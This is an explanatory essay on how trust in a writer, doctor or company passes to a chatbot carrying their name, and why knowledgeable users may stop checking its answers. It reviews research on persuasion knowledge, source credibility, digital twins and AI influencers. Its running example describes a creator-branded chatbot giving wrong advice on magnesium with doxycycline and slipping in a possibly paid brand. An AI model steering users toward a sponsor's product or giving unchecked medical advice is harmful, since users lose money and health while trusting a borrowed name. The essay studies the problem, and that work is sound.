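# Why user expertise can fail as a safeguard when trust in a creator passes to a chatbot

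## What are trust transfer, persuasion knowledge and user vigilance?

People often judge a chatbot by the person or organization behind it, such as an influencer, a doctor, a bank, a publisher or an AI company. Suppose a pharmacist has followed a nutrition writer for years and thinks well of her, and she now offers a chatbot that answers in her name and style. While taking the antibiotic doxycycline, he asks the chatbot whether he can keep taking magnesium. It replies that he can take both together at bedtime, and it recommends a brand. This is bad advice because magnesium binds to doxycycline in the gut, so less of the drug reaches the blood. Pharmacists know this, but he may not apply that knowledge to a reply in her voice.

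If he had written to the author herself, she would have read the question, answered from what she knows and put her reputation behind the reply. A language model writes the chatbot's replies, and she may never see them. A company she has hired probably runs the service, another company probably trained the model, and either may have written instructions that affect which products the chatbot mentions. Other pharmacists might have written in about the same mistake in a published article, but nobody else reads this exchange. The name at the top is the same, but his reasons for trusting it all date from before the chatbot existed.

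Consumer researchers worked out most of the vocabulary for this situation long before chatbots, while they were studying advertisements and online shops.

### The persuasion knowledge model

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders and their tactics. In their model, people learn about persuasion over time and use what they learn to cope with sales pitches. People draw on three kinds of belief, which Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis (2018) define in *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*. Topic knowledge is what a person believes about the subject of the message, agent knowledge is what they believe about the party responsible for it, and persuasion knowledge is what they believe about the tactics in it and the effects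 of those tactics. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, also count people's assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve as persuasion knowledge.

The pharmacist has plenty of topic knowledge. His agent knowledge is favourable, but it is about the writer, not the chatbot. He would need persuasion knowledge to recognise that a brand name in a helpful answer might be a paid placement.

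The "change of meaning" principle is the part of the model that matters most here. People make no effort to cope with an action they do not see as a tactic. Once they recognise it as a tactic, its meaning changes for them and they start to defend themselves. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, produced this change with one line of text. They relied on the well-documented finding that asking people whether they intend to do something makes them more likely to do it (or less likely, if they disapprove of it). They asked marketing students how likely they were to floss in the coming week, and a week later asked how often they had flossed.

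| What the students saw | Times flossed in the week (self-reported average) |
|---|---|
| No question about flossing | 6.41 |
| The question alone | 10.00 |
| The question, sponsored by the American Dental Association | 8.30 |
| The question, sponsored by a fictitious association of dental products manufacturers | 1.75 |

In a pretest, a separate group rated how far each version of the question seemed designed to persuade them. On a seven-point scale, the plain question scored 2.43, the version from a neutral sponsor 3.20 and the version from a self-interested sponsor 5.89. The behaviour reversed when the apparent motive changed, although the wording stayed the same. In a parallel test on eating fatty foods, naming the self-interested sponsor cancelled most of the effect but did not reverse it.

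Students who recognised the manufacturers' question as a persuasion tactic flossed less than students who weren't asked. Recognising the tactic made them resist it, but this didn't mean they judged correctly, since flossing less was bad for their teeth. When the question came from the Dental Association, a respected sponsor, it raised only a little suspicion and still increased flossing. In further experiments, Williams and colleagues found that people corrected for a recognised tactic only when they had enough mental capacity, and that teaching people about the effect beforehand weakened it.

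Persuasion knowledge does not always make people suspicious. Manika and colleagues repeat Friestad and Wright's warning against presuming that people respond badly whenever they draw on it. The response depends on whether their beliefs are favourable. In Manika and colleagues' study of a weight-control website run by Britain's National Health Service, people's beliefs about the NHS predicted their attitude to the site better than anything else measured, including their knowledge of weight control. They also reasoned that someone who trusts a persuader will interpret its tactics favourably. That may be harmless with a public health service, but with a chatbot, people may interpret tactics favourably on behalf of a party that has not earned it.

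### Source credibility

An older line of research examines the named source of a message rather than its tactics. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course booklets of four short articles, each with an author or periodical named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others saw the identical text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Nearly 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy beforehand, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

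Across the four topics, opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one, counting shifts towards the article minus shifts away from it. The students learned the facts about equally well either way, with 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz answers correct, so the difference was in how much they accepted. The effect varied by topic. The submarine article moved a net 36% of readers when it was attributed to Oppenheimer and a net 0% when it was attributed to *Pravda*, while on the future of cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The main analysis includes only the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

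Two details of this experiment matter for chatbots. First, every version named a source, so the experiment cannot show whether trusted names made the content more persuasive or distrusted names made it less so. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation. If they were right, a trusted name simply avoids the resistance that a less trusted one would have provoked. Second, after four weeks the net shift was roughly 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. The students had apparently stopped connecting the content with its source, so their distrust no longer protected them.

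Later researchers divided credibility into parts. In *Construction and Validation of a Scale to Measure Celebrity Endorsers' Perceived Expertise*, Ohanian (1990) built a 15-item questionnaire that scores a celebrity's expertise, trustworthiness and attractiveness by having people rate the celebrity between pairs of opposite words. Ohanian developed it on four samples and checked the scores against people's stated intention to buy and their view of the product's quality. *Validation of the Celebrity Endorsers' Credibility Scale* (2003) reports that the same structure held among 880 undergraduates in Singapore rating Chinese celebrities, and that the three parts were only moderately correlated. People can evidently consider someone an expert without considering her honest. The nutrition writer, for example, may know her field and still take money from a supplement maker.

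All of these scores measure what an audience perceives. Duenser and Douglas (2023) make this point about AI in *Who to Trust, How and Why*. They distinguish trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which is the user's attitude toward it, and the two may not match.

### Trust transfer

The pharmacist is judging a piece of software by someone else's record, whereas the students at Yale were judging the supposed author of the text in front of them. Trust transfer is a useful idea for understanding the pharmacist's judgment. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction of Hypertext Links* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) defines it as basing initial trust in an unknown party on that party's relationship with a source one already trusts.

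*Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites* (Stewart, 1999) explains trust transfer using balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider set out in 1958. Suppose Ann trusts a magazine that appears to be on good terms with a shop she has never heard of. If she distrusted the shop, her attitudes would clash. She can avoid the clash by trusting the shop. She could also think less of the magazine, or decide that the two have little to do with each other, but trusting the shop is easier when she knows nothing about it.

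*Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) tested the idea with web links. A link from one site to another made people more likely to think that the two organisations did business together and were similar. Those impressions raised trust in the linked site, which in turn raised the intention to buy. Showing a picture of a building to signal that a physical shop existed also raised the intention to buy. Psychologists call the impression that separate parties form a single group "entitativity", and people who have it tend to extend their judgment of one member to the others.

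People may not reliably discount a connection that somebody paid for. In a pretest with 114 people, Stewart and Zhang found that a link labelled as a partner's suggested a closer tie than one labelled as an advertiser's, but later work on links found no effect of that label.

A chatbot that speaks as the creator is a much closer tie than a link, since the two share a name, a manner and perhaps a face. The theory therefore predicts strong transfer, though only experiments on creator-branded chatbots can show whether it happens. Stewart noted in 1999 that whether trust can transfer may depend on the reason for the original trust. If the pharmacist trusts the writer because she would lose readers by giving bad advice, his trust is based on her incentives, and it applies to the chatbot only if her readers find out about its mistakes. If he trusts her because she has usually been right, he has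 evidence about her judgment but not about the model's.

### What a user can be expert in

Being an expert does not necessarily make the pharmacist safe, because "expertise" in a user can mean at least three different things. All three differ from the expertise that Ohanian's scale measures in a source.

Subject knowledge, also called topic knowledge, lets him see that the advice about magnesium is wrong. It matters whether a study measures what people know or what they think they know. Manika and colleagues take this distinction from the consumer researcher Merrie Brucks, who drew it in 1985. The two go together to a fair degree but have different effects, and the NHS study found that they related differently to people's beliefs about the agent and its tactics. The study also cites earlier work warning that people who rate their own knowledge highly "tend to be oblivious to their vulnerability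 to manipulation", so a self-rating is poor evidence that someone will catch an error.

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail, as measured by a test. A software engineer taking the same antibiotic may know that a language model can state a falsehood in perfect prose, and that a writer's style is no sign of her judgment. The engineer then has good reason to check the answer, but can't work out the right answer from that knowledge alone.

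Persuasion knowledge is distinct from knowledge of the subject or of AI. A retired advertising executive might know nothing about drug absorption or neural networks and still wonder who paid for the brand recommendation. A chatbot is steering when it promotes an option that serves someone other than the user, and it need not say anything false to do so. The recommended magnesium could be good but cost twice as much as the one beside it on the shelf. A pharmacist who checks the reply for pharmacological errors would find none in that recommendation.

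### Persona and provider

Agent knowledge is harder to apply, because a chatbot can have more than one creator. The persona is the person or organisation whose name and voice the chatbot carries. A provider is any organisation that built or deployed it. In the pharmacist's case, the persona is the nutrition writer, and the providers are the company that runs the service and the company that trained the model. When an AI company offers an assistant under its own brand, the persona and provider are the same. A bank that deploys a chatbot under its own name is the persona and a provider, but the underlying model may come from a supplier its customers have never heard of.

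Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust" in technology, in which people rely on the technology itself and also trust or distrust its supplier. The two can differ, as when someone dislikes a company's values but uses its product because it works or because an employer requires it. When a chatbot borrows a writer's persona, the writer becomes a third party to consider. The pharmacist's agent knowledge may be detailed and accurate about the writer but include nothing about the firm that decides which brands the chatbot mentions, which is the agent he needs to assess.

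Research on persuasion knowledge has begun to address such arrangements. Isaac and Calder (2023), in *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape*, argue that once brands place their content inside news and entertainment, the persuasion knowledge model must include what people know about how marketing works in those media and the cues that bring that knowledge to mind. Watson, Valsesia and Segal (2024), in *Assessing AI receptivity through a persuasion knowledge lens*, treat the AI itself as the persuasion agent. They group research on why people accept or avoid AI by the properties of the AI (such as how human it seems), the properties of the user, and the context (such as the type of decision). Treating the AI as an agent is useful because users might cope with a chatbot's reply as a persuasion attempt, not just receive it as information. However, the scheme has no separate category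 for the party behind the AI, and much of the user's trust comes from that party when a chatbot carries a creator's name.

### User vigilance and the hope placed in it

Scrutiny is the effort a user spends on judging whether a particular output is right. User vigilance is the broader readiness to scrutinise, to notice errors or steering, and to act on what one notices. It can fail at any of these steps. The pharmacist might skim the reply because he trusts the writer. He might read it closely and catch the mistake about magnesium, but miss the placement of the brand. Or he might notice both and do nothing about either, so that he is safe but the next person to ask gets the same advice.

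Developers and regulators usually combine several safeguards, such as testing before release, filters on outputs and review of complaints, so that each can catch failures the others miss. Knowledgeable users could form another layer by catching what the rest let through. The user is the only person present at every answer and knows his own circumstances better than any filter does, and this user also knows that the advice is bad. But this safeguard works only if he checks a reply that comes under a name he trusts, and there are reasons he might not. It also requires enough people like him among the chatbot's users, and most people who ask whether they can take magnesium with an antibiotic ask because they do not know.

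## Does trust in a creator pass to the chatbot that carries the creator's name?

Balance theory predicts that people who trust a writer will extend that trust to a chatbot that carries her name. Researchers have tested something close to this with software copies of actors, doctors, bloggers and online sellers, and their results appear to conflict. In some studies the copy benefits from resembling the person, while in others people respond less favorably to the copy than to the person.

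Most of the conflict arises because the teams compared the copy with different things. Some compared it with similar software that had no real person behind it, which shows whether a name or face adds anything. Others compared it with the real person, which shows whether anything is lost. The evidence suggests, roughly, that a copy does better than an anonymous chatbot but worse than the real person.

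### The same software with and without a known face

A digital twin is an avatar that replicates a specific person's identity, controlled by either AI or a human operator. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on twins that do customer service. When the twin looked like a celebrity, people judged it more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, and engaged with it more, whether AI or a human controlled it. The likeness did not improve the twin's actual performance, but it softened people's reactions when the twin made errors.

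*Celebrity at Your Service* (2023), an earlier conference paper on the same question, used a digital copy of the actor Hugh Jackman as its customer service agent. The more users saw the agent as a celebrity, the more able, benevolent and honest they thought it was, and the more willing they were to use the service. Jackman isn't known for customer service, so his fame gave them no evidence that the agent would be good at it. The pharmacist has a better reason for his trust, since he is trusting a nutrition writer about nutrition.

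The result on errors matters most for vigilance. People who reacted to an error had noticed it, so the likeness seems to have affected how they responded afterwards. A chatbot's mistakes are some of the best evidence of how reliable it is, and a user who forgives them easily will take longer to learn that it is unreliable. Indiana University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, a summary of this research programme, raises the manipulation of users as an ethical concern. Still, forgiving an error is different from missing it, and people may be less forgiving about medicines than about customer service.

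A famous identity doesn't make people trust software that seems unintelligent. Qi, Wang and Tang (2026), in *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase*, compared digital twins of celebrities and experts with lifelike digital humans that copied no public figure. When the system was highly intelligent, expert twins earned the most cognitive trust (trust based on judged competence), and both kinds of twin earned more emotional trust than the generic figure. When the system was less intelligent, identity made no significant difference to cognitive trust, and the generic figure earned more emotional trust than the twins. The twins' loss of advantage in less intelligent systems gives users little protection against a fluent language model, because its wrong answer about magnesium reads as well as a right one.

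In *Influencer Marketing Effectiveness*, a doctoral thesis at Durham University, Pan (2025) isolated the effect of telling viewers that an AI influencer was a clone of a real one. Women watched a clip from a shopping livestream in which an influencer recommended a handbag. One group saw a real woman. The other two saw the same AI-generated video of her, but one group read that it showed an AI clone of a real influencer, and the other read that the influencer was an AI creation with no human counterpart. All three groups then gave ratings on five-point scales.

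| Average rating (1 to 5) | Real influencer | AI clone of a real influencer | Invented AI influencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | 3.33 | 3.19 | 2.72 |
| Competence | 3.61 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Warmth | 3.88 | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| One-sided sense of friendship | 2.35 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| Engagement (wish to follow, comment, share or recommend) | 2.19 | 1.88 | 1.65 |

The backstory alone raised credibility by almost half a point. The clone was rated nearly as high as the real woman on credibility and competence, and neither difference was statistically significant. It fell further behind her on warmth. The clone's better ratings did not clearly lead to more engagement, since its lead over the invented influencer on that measure could easily have been due to chance.

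Pan dropped 103 of the 386 women who passed the attention check because they failed a further check on whether they had understood which kind of influencer they were watching. That left 104 women in each of the first two groups and only 75 in the third, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. In a second experiment with 332 men and women, participants again found the clone more credible than the invented influencer, but the differences in warmth, competence and friendship were no longer significant. The finding about credibility is therefore the most reliable.

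Participants knew the influencer, called Lila, only from a short written introduction, so they had no long-standing goodwill towards her to pass on. The finding may instead mean that hearing a real person exists makes an AI figure more believable. That would help any creator's chatbot, even if the user had never heard of the creator, but it isn't trust transfer in the strict sense. The experiments with celebrities come closer to testing trust transfer, since people already had opinions about the celebrities.

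### The copy compared with the person

Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, showed 211 people in China a short video that encouraged screening for pancreatic cancer. The same man delivered the same message each time. Some viewers saw him in a white coat, labelled as a hospital oncologist, and others saw him in casual clothes, labelled as a video blogger. In each role, some viewers saw the man himself and others saw an AI avatar of him, with a notice that AI had generated the video. The researchers told everyone that the man had written the message.

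On a seven-point scale, the average intention to get screened was 5.80 after the human video and 5.44 after the avatar video. The researchers also asked viewers how responsible the speaker was for the information's validity, accuracy and possible consequences. Viewers held the avatar less responsible, and this difference statistically accounted for the drop in intention. The loss of perceived responsibility was nearly three times as large for the doctor as for the blogger (coefficients of −0.54 and −0.19). Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a doctor to stand behind what he says, so an avatar that can't do so falls further short. They found that the indirect path through responsibility was stronger for the doctor, but they did not directly test whether screening intentions fell more for him.

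These viewers seem to have been sensible to give the avatar's advice less weight. The nutrition writer doesn't put her reputation behind each reply from her chatbot, and the viewers apparently sensed something similar about the avatar, even though the man had written its script. A chatbot's users have more reason to give its advice less weight, because no human wrote the reply. It's uncertain whether they do, because this avatar only read a script and answered no questions. The viewers' caution also didn't make them better judges of the message, since they were less inclined to take the advice even though it was word for word the same.

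The result also fits Qi and colleagues' finding that expert twins earn the most cognitive trust. An expert starts with more trust than a blogger or an anonymous figure. A copy of the expert can therefore lose more trust than a copy of a blogger and still be trusted more than software with nobody's name on it.

### Replies that followers know are automated

In 2024 the Chinese social network Weibo let top influencers switch on an AI agent that uses their accounts to reply to comments. *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?* (Levitt, 2026) reports that researchers found 225 influencers who had done so that summer, and that the agent answered about 5% of comments. *When Influencers Delegate Replies* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues) compared followers who received an AI reply with followers who didn't, before and after the reply arrived. Those who received one commented more on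 the influencer's later posts for around two weeks, an increase of about 0.1 posts a day against an average of 0.29.

Weibo puts an "AI Agent" tag beside the account name on every such reply. The influencer can only turn the feature on or off, and cannot write, edit or approve the replies. The researchers showed an example to 300 people on a survey site, and 83% thought AI had generated it with little or no involvement by the influencer. So most followers probably knew that AI wrote the replies and responded anyway. Gao told Levitt that people who know the reply comes from AI "still feel the human touch".

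The effect was larger when the AI reply was relevant, prompt and in the influencer's style, and it was larger among loyal followers. An AI reply had no detectable effect on posts where the influencer had already answered somebody personally. These results suggest that followers treated the agent as a partial stand-in for the influencer and lost interest in it once the influencer had replied. They count against the simpler explanation that any reply at all reminds people to come back.

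The effect was weaker for commercialised influencers, perhaps because followers who are used to sales pitches are quicker to suspect another. But it extended to sponsored posts as well as ordinary ones, so an automated reply can steer people towards an advertisement even when they can see that the reply is automated.

Commenting is very different from relying on advice. In one exchange that Levitt describes, a follower responds to a post about carrot juice by saying she likes the tomato flavour, and the agent, which has never tasted either, replies that the tomato is great too. The follower loses nothing by enjoying the reply, and she can keep commenting without believing it.

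### When the name belongs to the provider

Many AI tools carry the name of the organisation that built or deployed them, such as a bank-branded adviser chatbot or a legal publisher's research tool. The most detailed evidence on how users reason about such a name concerns Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected centre for the study of birds, develops it. In *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular users, chosen for their varying knowledge of birds and AI.

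Users judged the app's ability mainly from their own experience with it. They judged its integrity by the lab's reputation, because nobody outside the lab could see how the app worked. One user who knew little about birds reported trusting the app because the lab "does excellent, excellent stuff". That user had doubted an identification once or twice but still trusted the app. This is close to the pattern that should worry anyone who counts on users to catch errors, although this user had little knowledge to help them pursue the doubt.

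People who knew more about birds trusted the app too, but they checked its identifications. They considered whether the species was common in the area and whether it was hard to identify. Some compared their photographs with the app's reference pictures, or tried to see a bird that the app had identified only by sound. Four users rejected any identification they couldn't confirm, and three of them were in the group that knew most about birds. Three users with little bird knowledge said they couldn't really tell how accurate the app was. Two of them were in the group with the strongest background in AI, which evidently did not help them recognise a wrong identification.

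This gives a little support to the idea that expertise still works as a safeguard when people trust a creator. But the interviews relied on 20 people's accounts of their own habits. Birders also enjoy identifying birds, so checking is part of the hobby, whereas the pharmacist just wants to know when to take his tablets. Everyone in the study used an app with the Cornell name on it, and without a comparison group using the same app under an unknown name, we can't tell whether the lab's reputation made people check less.

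Survey data can't fill this gap. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults and found that trust in AI companies and trust in AI technologies were closely correlated, at 0.67 (where 1 would be a perfect match). This may not show trust passing from provider to product. Trust in AI also had a correlation of 0.62 with a single question about trusting governments, so some people may simply be more trusting than others. The survey also asked only about companies in general. A test of transfer would show people the same chatbot under different companies' names and see whether their behaviour changed, which none of the studies described here does.

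Trust can also pass from the chatbot to the firm. De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, had 160 people order from a fast-food delivery service through a working chatbot. For about half of them, the chatbot introduced itself with the words "I am a chatbot". Both versions otherwise followed the same script and worked properly, but the people who read those words trusted the firm less. The firm was fictitious, and 94% of participants knew it, so it had no reputation to soften the effect.

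The risk of losing readers' trust over a chatbot's bad advice may not keep creators honest, because trust can also depend on things unrelated to the advice. The firm in this experiment lost trust for admitting that its agent was a machine, even though the agent had made no mistakes. In a second experiment, De Cicco and colleagues found that the penalty vanished when the chatbot had a warmer, more sociable manner. A firm would learn from this to make its chatbot friendlier, which would not make its answers more accurate.

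### Why trust ratings are a poor measure of reliance

Most of these studies asked people how much they trusted something. Sartore and Signori (2026), in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, found that we can't safely assume people will follow advice from a source they rate highly or be careful with advice from one they rate poorly. They gave 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message recommending either mammography or psychotherapy. The message came from either a human professional or a lifelike avatar of the same professional, clearly labelled as artificial intelligence.

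| Average rating (1 to 7) | Human professional | Labelled AI avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.73 | 5.08 |
| Accuracy of the message | 5.64 | 5.25 |
| Intention to act | 4.72 | 4.82 |

The women trusted the avatar less and thought its message less accurate, but they were just as willing to act on it. Sartore and Signori suggest that when a message concerns people's own health, they think about the content and give less weight to who is speaking. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not measure how much the topic mattered to each woman and had no low-stakes topic for comparison. The explanation would also need to account for why the effect of the source on intentions differed slightly between mammography and psychotherapy.

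"Just as willing" also needs qualification. The averages and the spread of answers are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 0.3 points in the human's favour to nearly 0.5 in the avatar's, so the experiment rules out a large penalty for the avatar but not a small one.

This result seems to contradict the cancer-screening experiment, where the avatar did lower people's intentions. Sartore and Signori think the results differ because they disclosed the AI fully, while earlier designs concealed it or only hinted at it. That can't be right about the screening study, because its avatar videos carried an AI notice and Wang and colleagues excluded viewers who failed to recognise what they were watching. Other differences between the studies could explain the results, since the samples differed in country, age and sex, and the messages were about different treatments.

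In both experiments, trust ratings explained little about what people intended to do. In the screening study, perceived trustworthiness did not significantly account for the fall in intentions. In Pan's second experiment, people rated the clone more credible overall than the invented influencer, yet they offered more for headphones when the invented influencer promoted them (an average of £24.13, against £15.78 for the clone). Similarly, the birders rejected some of Merlin's answers even though they said they trusted it.

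The mismatch makes sense because, as Kim and colleagues point out, trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something a person does. They add that if nothing is at stake in an experiment, a trust rating measures only confidence, not trust. A rating also covers a source in general, whereas reliance concerns a particular answer. The pharmacist might rate the writer's chatbot three out of seven for trust and still follow its advice about magnesium, because the question seems minor, the answer sounds plausible and looking it up would be a nuisance. Another pharmacist might rate it six and still check every answer out of habit.

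A label that lowers trust ratings may therefore not change behaviour. If a warning makes users rate a creator's chatbot as less trustworthy, researchers still need to test whether those users check more of its answers.

Intentions are only a partial improvement on ratings, since people often fail to do what they intend. They are also a weak measure here because both health messages gave the same advice whoever delivered it, so following the avatar was no worse than following the human. To find out whether a trusted name makes people careless, researchers need to include wrong answers and count how many people follow them with and without the name.

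### An experiment that crosses the name with the user's knowledge

None of these experiments compared the effect of a creator's name with the effect of the user's knowledge of the subject. The interviews about Merlin come closest, but they include no comparison without the Cornell name. *When customers know it's AI* (2025) compared human and AI communication after a service failure and found that people more familiar with generative AI were more critical. But familiarity with AI is different from knowledge of the subject, and the experiment varied whether the agent was human, not whose name it carried.

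In a direct test, pharmacists and people with no training would put the same questions to the same chatbot, which would get a few answers wrong. For half of each group, the chatbot would carry the name of a writer they already follow, and for the rest it would carry no name. If the pharmacists caught fewer errors under the writer's name, then trusting her would have kept them from using some of their expertise. The test should also include some accurate answers that favour a paying brand, because a pharmacist who spots every mistake about magnesium might still buy that brand's more expensive bottle.

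## Why would a knowledgeable user stop checking a trusted source?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on pharmacists, but psychologists and consumer researchers have tested parts of it separately, some decades before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Their results suggest several reasons why someone who could catch an error might never look for one, including trust in the source and, less obviously, the user's own knowledge.

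### Honest sources get less scrutiny

Checking takes effort, and people skip it when they feel sure a message is right. Many psychologists describe this with the elaboration likelihood model, in which people judge a message either by working through its arguments or by taking a shortcut, such as relying on who sent it. *Central and Peripheral Routes* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) gives "If an expert says it, it must be true" as an example of a shortcut. In experiments that varied both the source's expertise and the quality of the arguments, expertise swayed people who had little motivation to scrutinise the message, while people with the motivation and the ability usually went by the arguments.

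A pharmacist reading about drug interactions can evaluate the claims, so on this model he only needs the motivation, which trust in the source can take away. Priester and Petty tested this in three experiments in *Source Attributions and Persuasion* (1995). Researchers measure scrutiny by giving some people strong arguments for a position and others weak ones. Careful readers find the strong version much more convincing, so if both versions persuade about equally well, people probably weren't reading carefully.

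Priester and Petty made a source seem honest either by describing his past honesty or by having him take a position that people didn't expect of him. When the source seemed honest, people who don't much enjoy thinking (those low in "need for cognition") scrutinised the message less. People who do enjoy thinking scrutinised it equally whether or not the source seemed honest. But expertise doesn't guarantee that someone enjoys thinking, and a pharmacist may not feel like thinking hard about his own tablets.

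A source gains trust by taking an unexpected position that seems to go against their own interests. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) explains that people expect others to argue for their own interests, so they infer that someone who does the opposite must be telling the truth. They then see little need to check. A nutrition writer earns this trust when she tells readers to skip supplements she could have sold them. Her name on a chatbot would then be especially valuable to a supplement maker.

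Surprise makes people read more carefully when it doesn't increase their trust in the writer. In Petty and colleagues' first experiment, 66 students read the opening of an essay about who should receive a university scholarship. They trusted the writer more when he recommended another student instead of himself. When he recommended a group he didn't belong to over his own, they were surprised but didn't trust him more, perhaps because he also seemed disloyal. A second experiment found that this kind of surprise made people read more carefully.

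*Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* reports that people also scrutinised a message more when its source had an unexpected combination of expertise and likability, or of expertise and honesty. A popular expert with a good reputation wouldn't surprise people in this way. Her chatbot might if it sounded unlike her, but its designers will try to make it sound like her.

### Knowledge can make people complacent

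People also skip checks because they think they already know what they will find. Wood and Lynch (2002), in *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning*, studied this with medicines. In their first study, students read a booklet about either allergy drugs or tooth whitening, so that one group knew more about allergy drugs. Everyone then read, at their own pace, about an invented allergy drug called Certizol and took a quiz on how to use it. Only some of Certizol's instructions matched those for existing drugs.

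For half the students, the leaflet said that Certizol had "few" side effects, like the drugs already on the market. For the rest, it said "no" side effects, which hinted that this drug was different. The more knowledgeable students did better than the others when they got the hint, but worse when they didn't. The hint made no significant difference to the students who knew less.

A second study used an invented illness, "optic migraines", and replaced the hint with a chance to win $50 for a good quiz score. Some students heard about the prize before reading about the new drug, and others only afterwards. A third study did the same with Certizol, comparing students with and without allergies.

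| Average quiz score | More prior knowledge | Less prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: no hint that the drug was different | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Study 1: hint that the drug was different | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Study 2: prize announced after reading | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| Study 2: prize announced before reading | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Study 3: prize announced after reading | 18.2 | 19.4 |
| Study 3: prize announced before reading | 22.3 | 20.2 |

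All the students had the same reason to try hard on the quiz, but only those who heard about the prize before reading had a reason to read carefully. Knowledgeable students did better when they heard early, so those who heard late had been able to learn the material but hadn't made the effort. In the second study, the improvement came from questions about how the new drug differed from the old ones, where existing knowledge misleads.

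The evidence for complacency is weaker than it looks in the table. Without a hint or an early prize, the knowledgeable students scored lower in all three studies, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first. The evidence that they improved when they had a reason to pay attention is stronger, since that effect was significant in all three. A student who has just read a booklet also knows far less than a pharmacist, and the quiz tested whether people had learned correct instructions, not whether they could spot wrong ones.

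Even so, the result applies fairly directly to a chatbot that carries a familiar name. Wood and Lynch advise companies to make it obvious when a product differs from what people know. Their example is Zithromax, an antibiotic whose maker packed the pills in individual booklets instead of cheaper bottles because the dosing schedule was unusual. A creator's chatbot does the opposite, since its familiar name and tone suggest that nothing has changed, although a different process now produces the advice.

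The creator's record may also make users slow to learn about the chatbot. Cunha, Janiszewski and Laran (2008), in *Protection of Prior Learning in Complex Consumer Learning Environments*, found that after people learned that a product feature predicted a benefit, they learned less about that feature than about new ones. If names work like product features, a reader who has learned that a writer's name means good advice may be slow to notice that it no longer does. This is a guess, because the study didn't test names.

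### Suspicion needs a visible motive and spare attention

The pharmacist could also protect himself with persuasion knowledge, his understanding of how and why people try to influence him, but he can have this knowledge without using it. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) compared shoppers dealing with a salesperson to people watching the exchange. The shoppers had to keep up their side of the conversation, which left them less attention than the observers had for considering the salesperson's motives.

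When an ulterior motive came easily to mind, both groups used their persuasion knowledge. When the motive was less obvious, the shoppers were less likely than the observers to use that knowledge, and they thought the salesperson more sincere. For example, a compliment before a purchase looks like part of the pitch, but the same compliment after the customer has paid has no obvious purpose, so it takes some thought to suspect a motive.

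A chatbot's user is in the same position as the shopper. The pharmacist is thinking about when to take his tablets, and the reply feels like help because he asked the question himself. A brand name in the middle of the reply is therefore less likely to make him suspicious, just as a compliment after a sale is less suspicious than one before it. Someone reading over his shoulder might wonder whether the company paid for the mention.

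A knowledgeable user may think about a persuader's methods without becoming suspicious. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which using knowledge of persuasion could make a message seem more credible.

Suspicion can also change what people think without changing what they plan to do. In *The persuasive power of social media influencers*, Liu and Zheng (2024) studied parasocial relationships, the one-sided friendships followers form with people they only see online. Followers with a stronger relationship to an influencer saw the brands the influencer recommended as more credible and were more inclined to buy the products. Persuasion knowledge weakened the relationship's link to brand credibility but had no detectable effect on its link to the intention to buy.

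A follower may know that the influencer gets paid, think a bit less of the brand for it, and still buy the vitamins because she likes him. However, failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none.

### A chatbot doesn't seem to want anything

People tend to assume that a machine has no aims of its own, so if suspicion starts with a motive, they have less reason to suspect a machine than a person. *AI versus Human* (2023), a study of influencers, found in its first experiment that people saw an AI influencer as controlled from outside and didn't read larger intentions into its behaviour, as they did with a human. It is sensible to see the influencer as controlled from outside, but a user who does should also ask who controls it and what they want, which people apparently don't do.

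*AI vs. Human Streamers* (2026) compared AI and human presenters in two experiments on live-stream shopping, where a presenter demonstrates products and answers viewers' questions while urging them to buy before the offer ends. Under a high-pressure pitch, viewers thought the AI was trying less hard than the human to persuade them. They were then less suspicious of its claims and more willing to buy. The difference between the two presenters shrank under a low-pressure pitch.

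The theory behind the experiments is that viewers know human presenters earn commission and software doesn't. But the account's owner still makes money when software does the presenting. The AI's advantage was larger on independent accounts than on a brand's official account, where viewers already expect promotion. A chatbot in a writer's name is more like an independent account, so her readers may be especially likely to overlook the commercial interest behind it.

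This result supports only a limited conclusion, because the advantage depended on pressure. A helpful reply that mentions one brand applies hardly any pressure, so people may suspect neither the human nor the machine. Low suspicion is also different from trust. In its second experiment, *AI versus Human* found that the AI influencer changed people's attitudes and behaviour less than the human did, apparently because people found it less credible.

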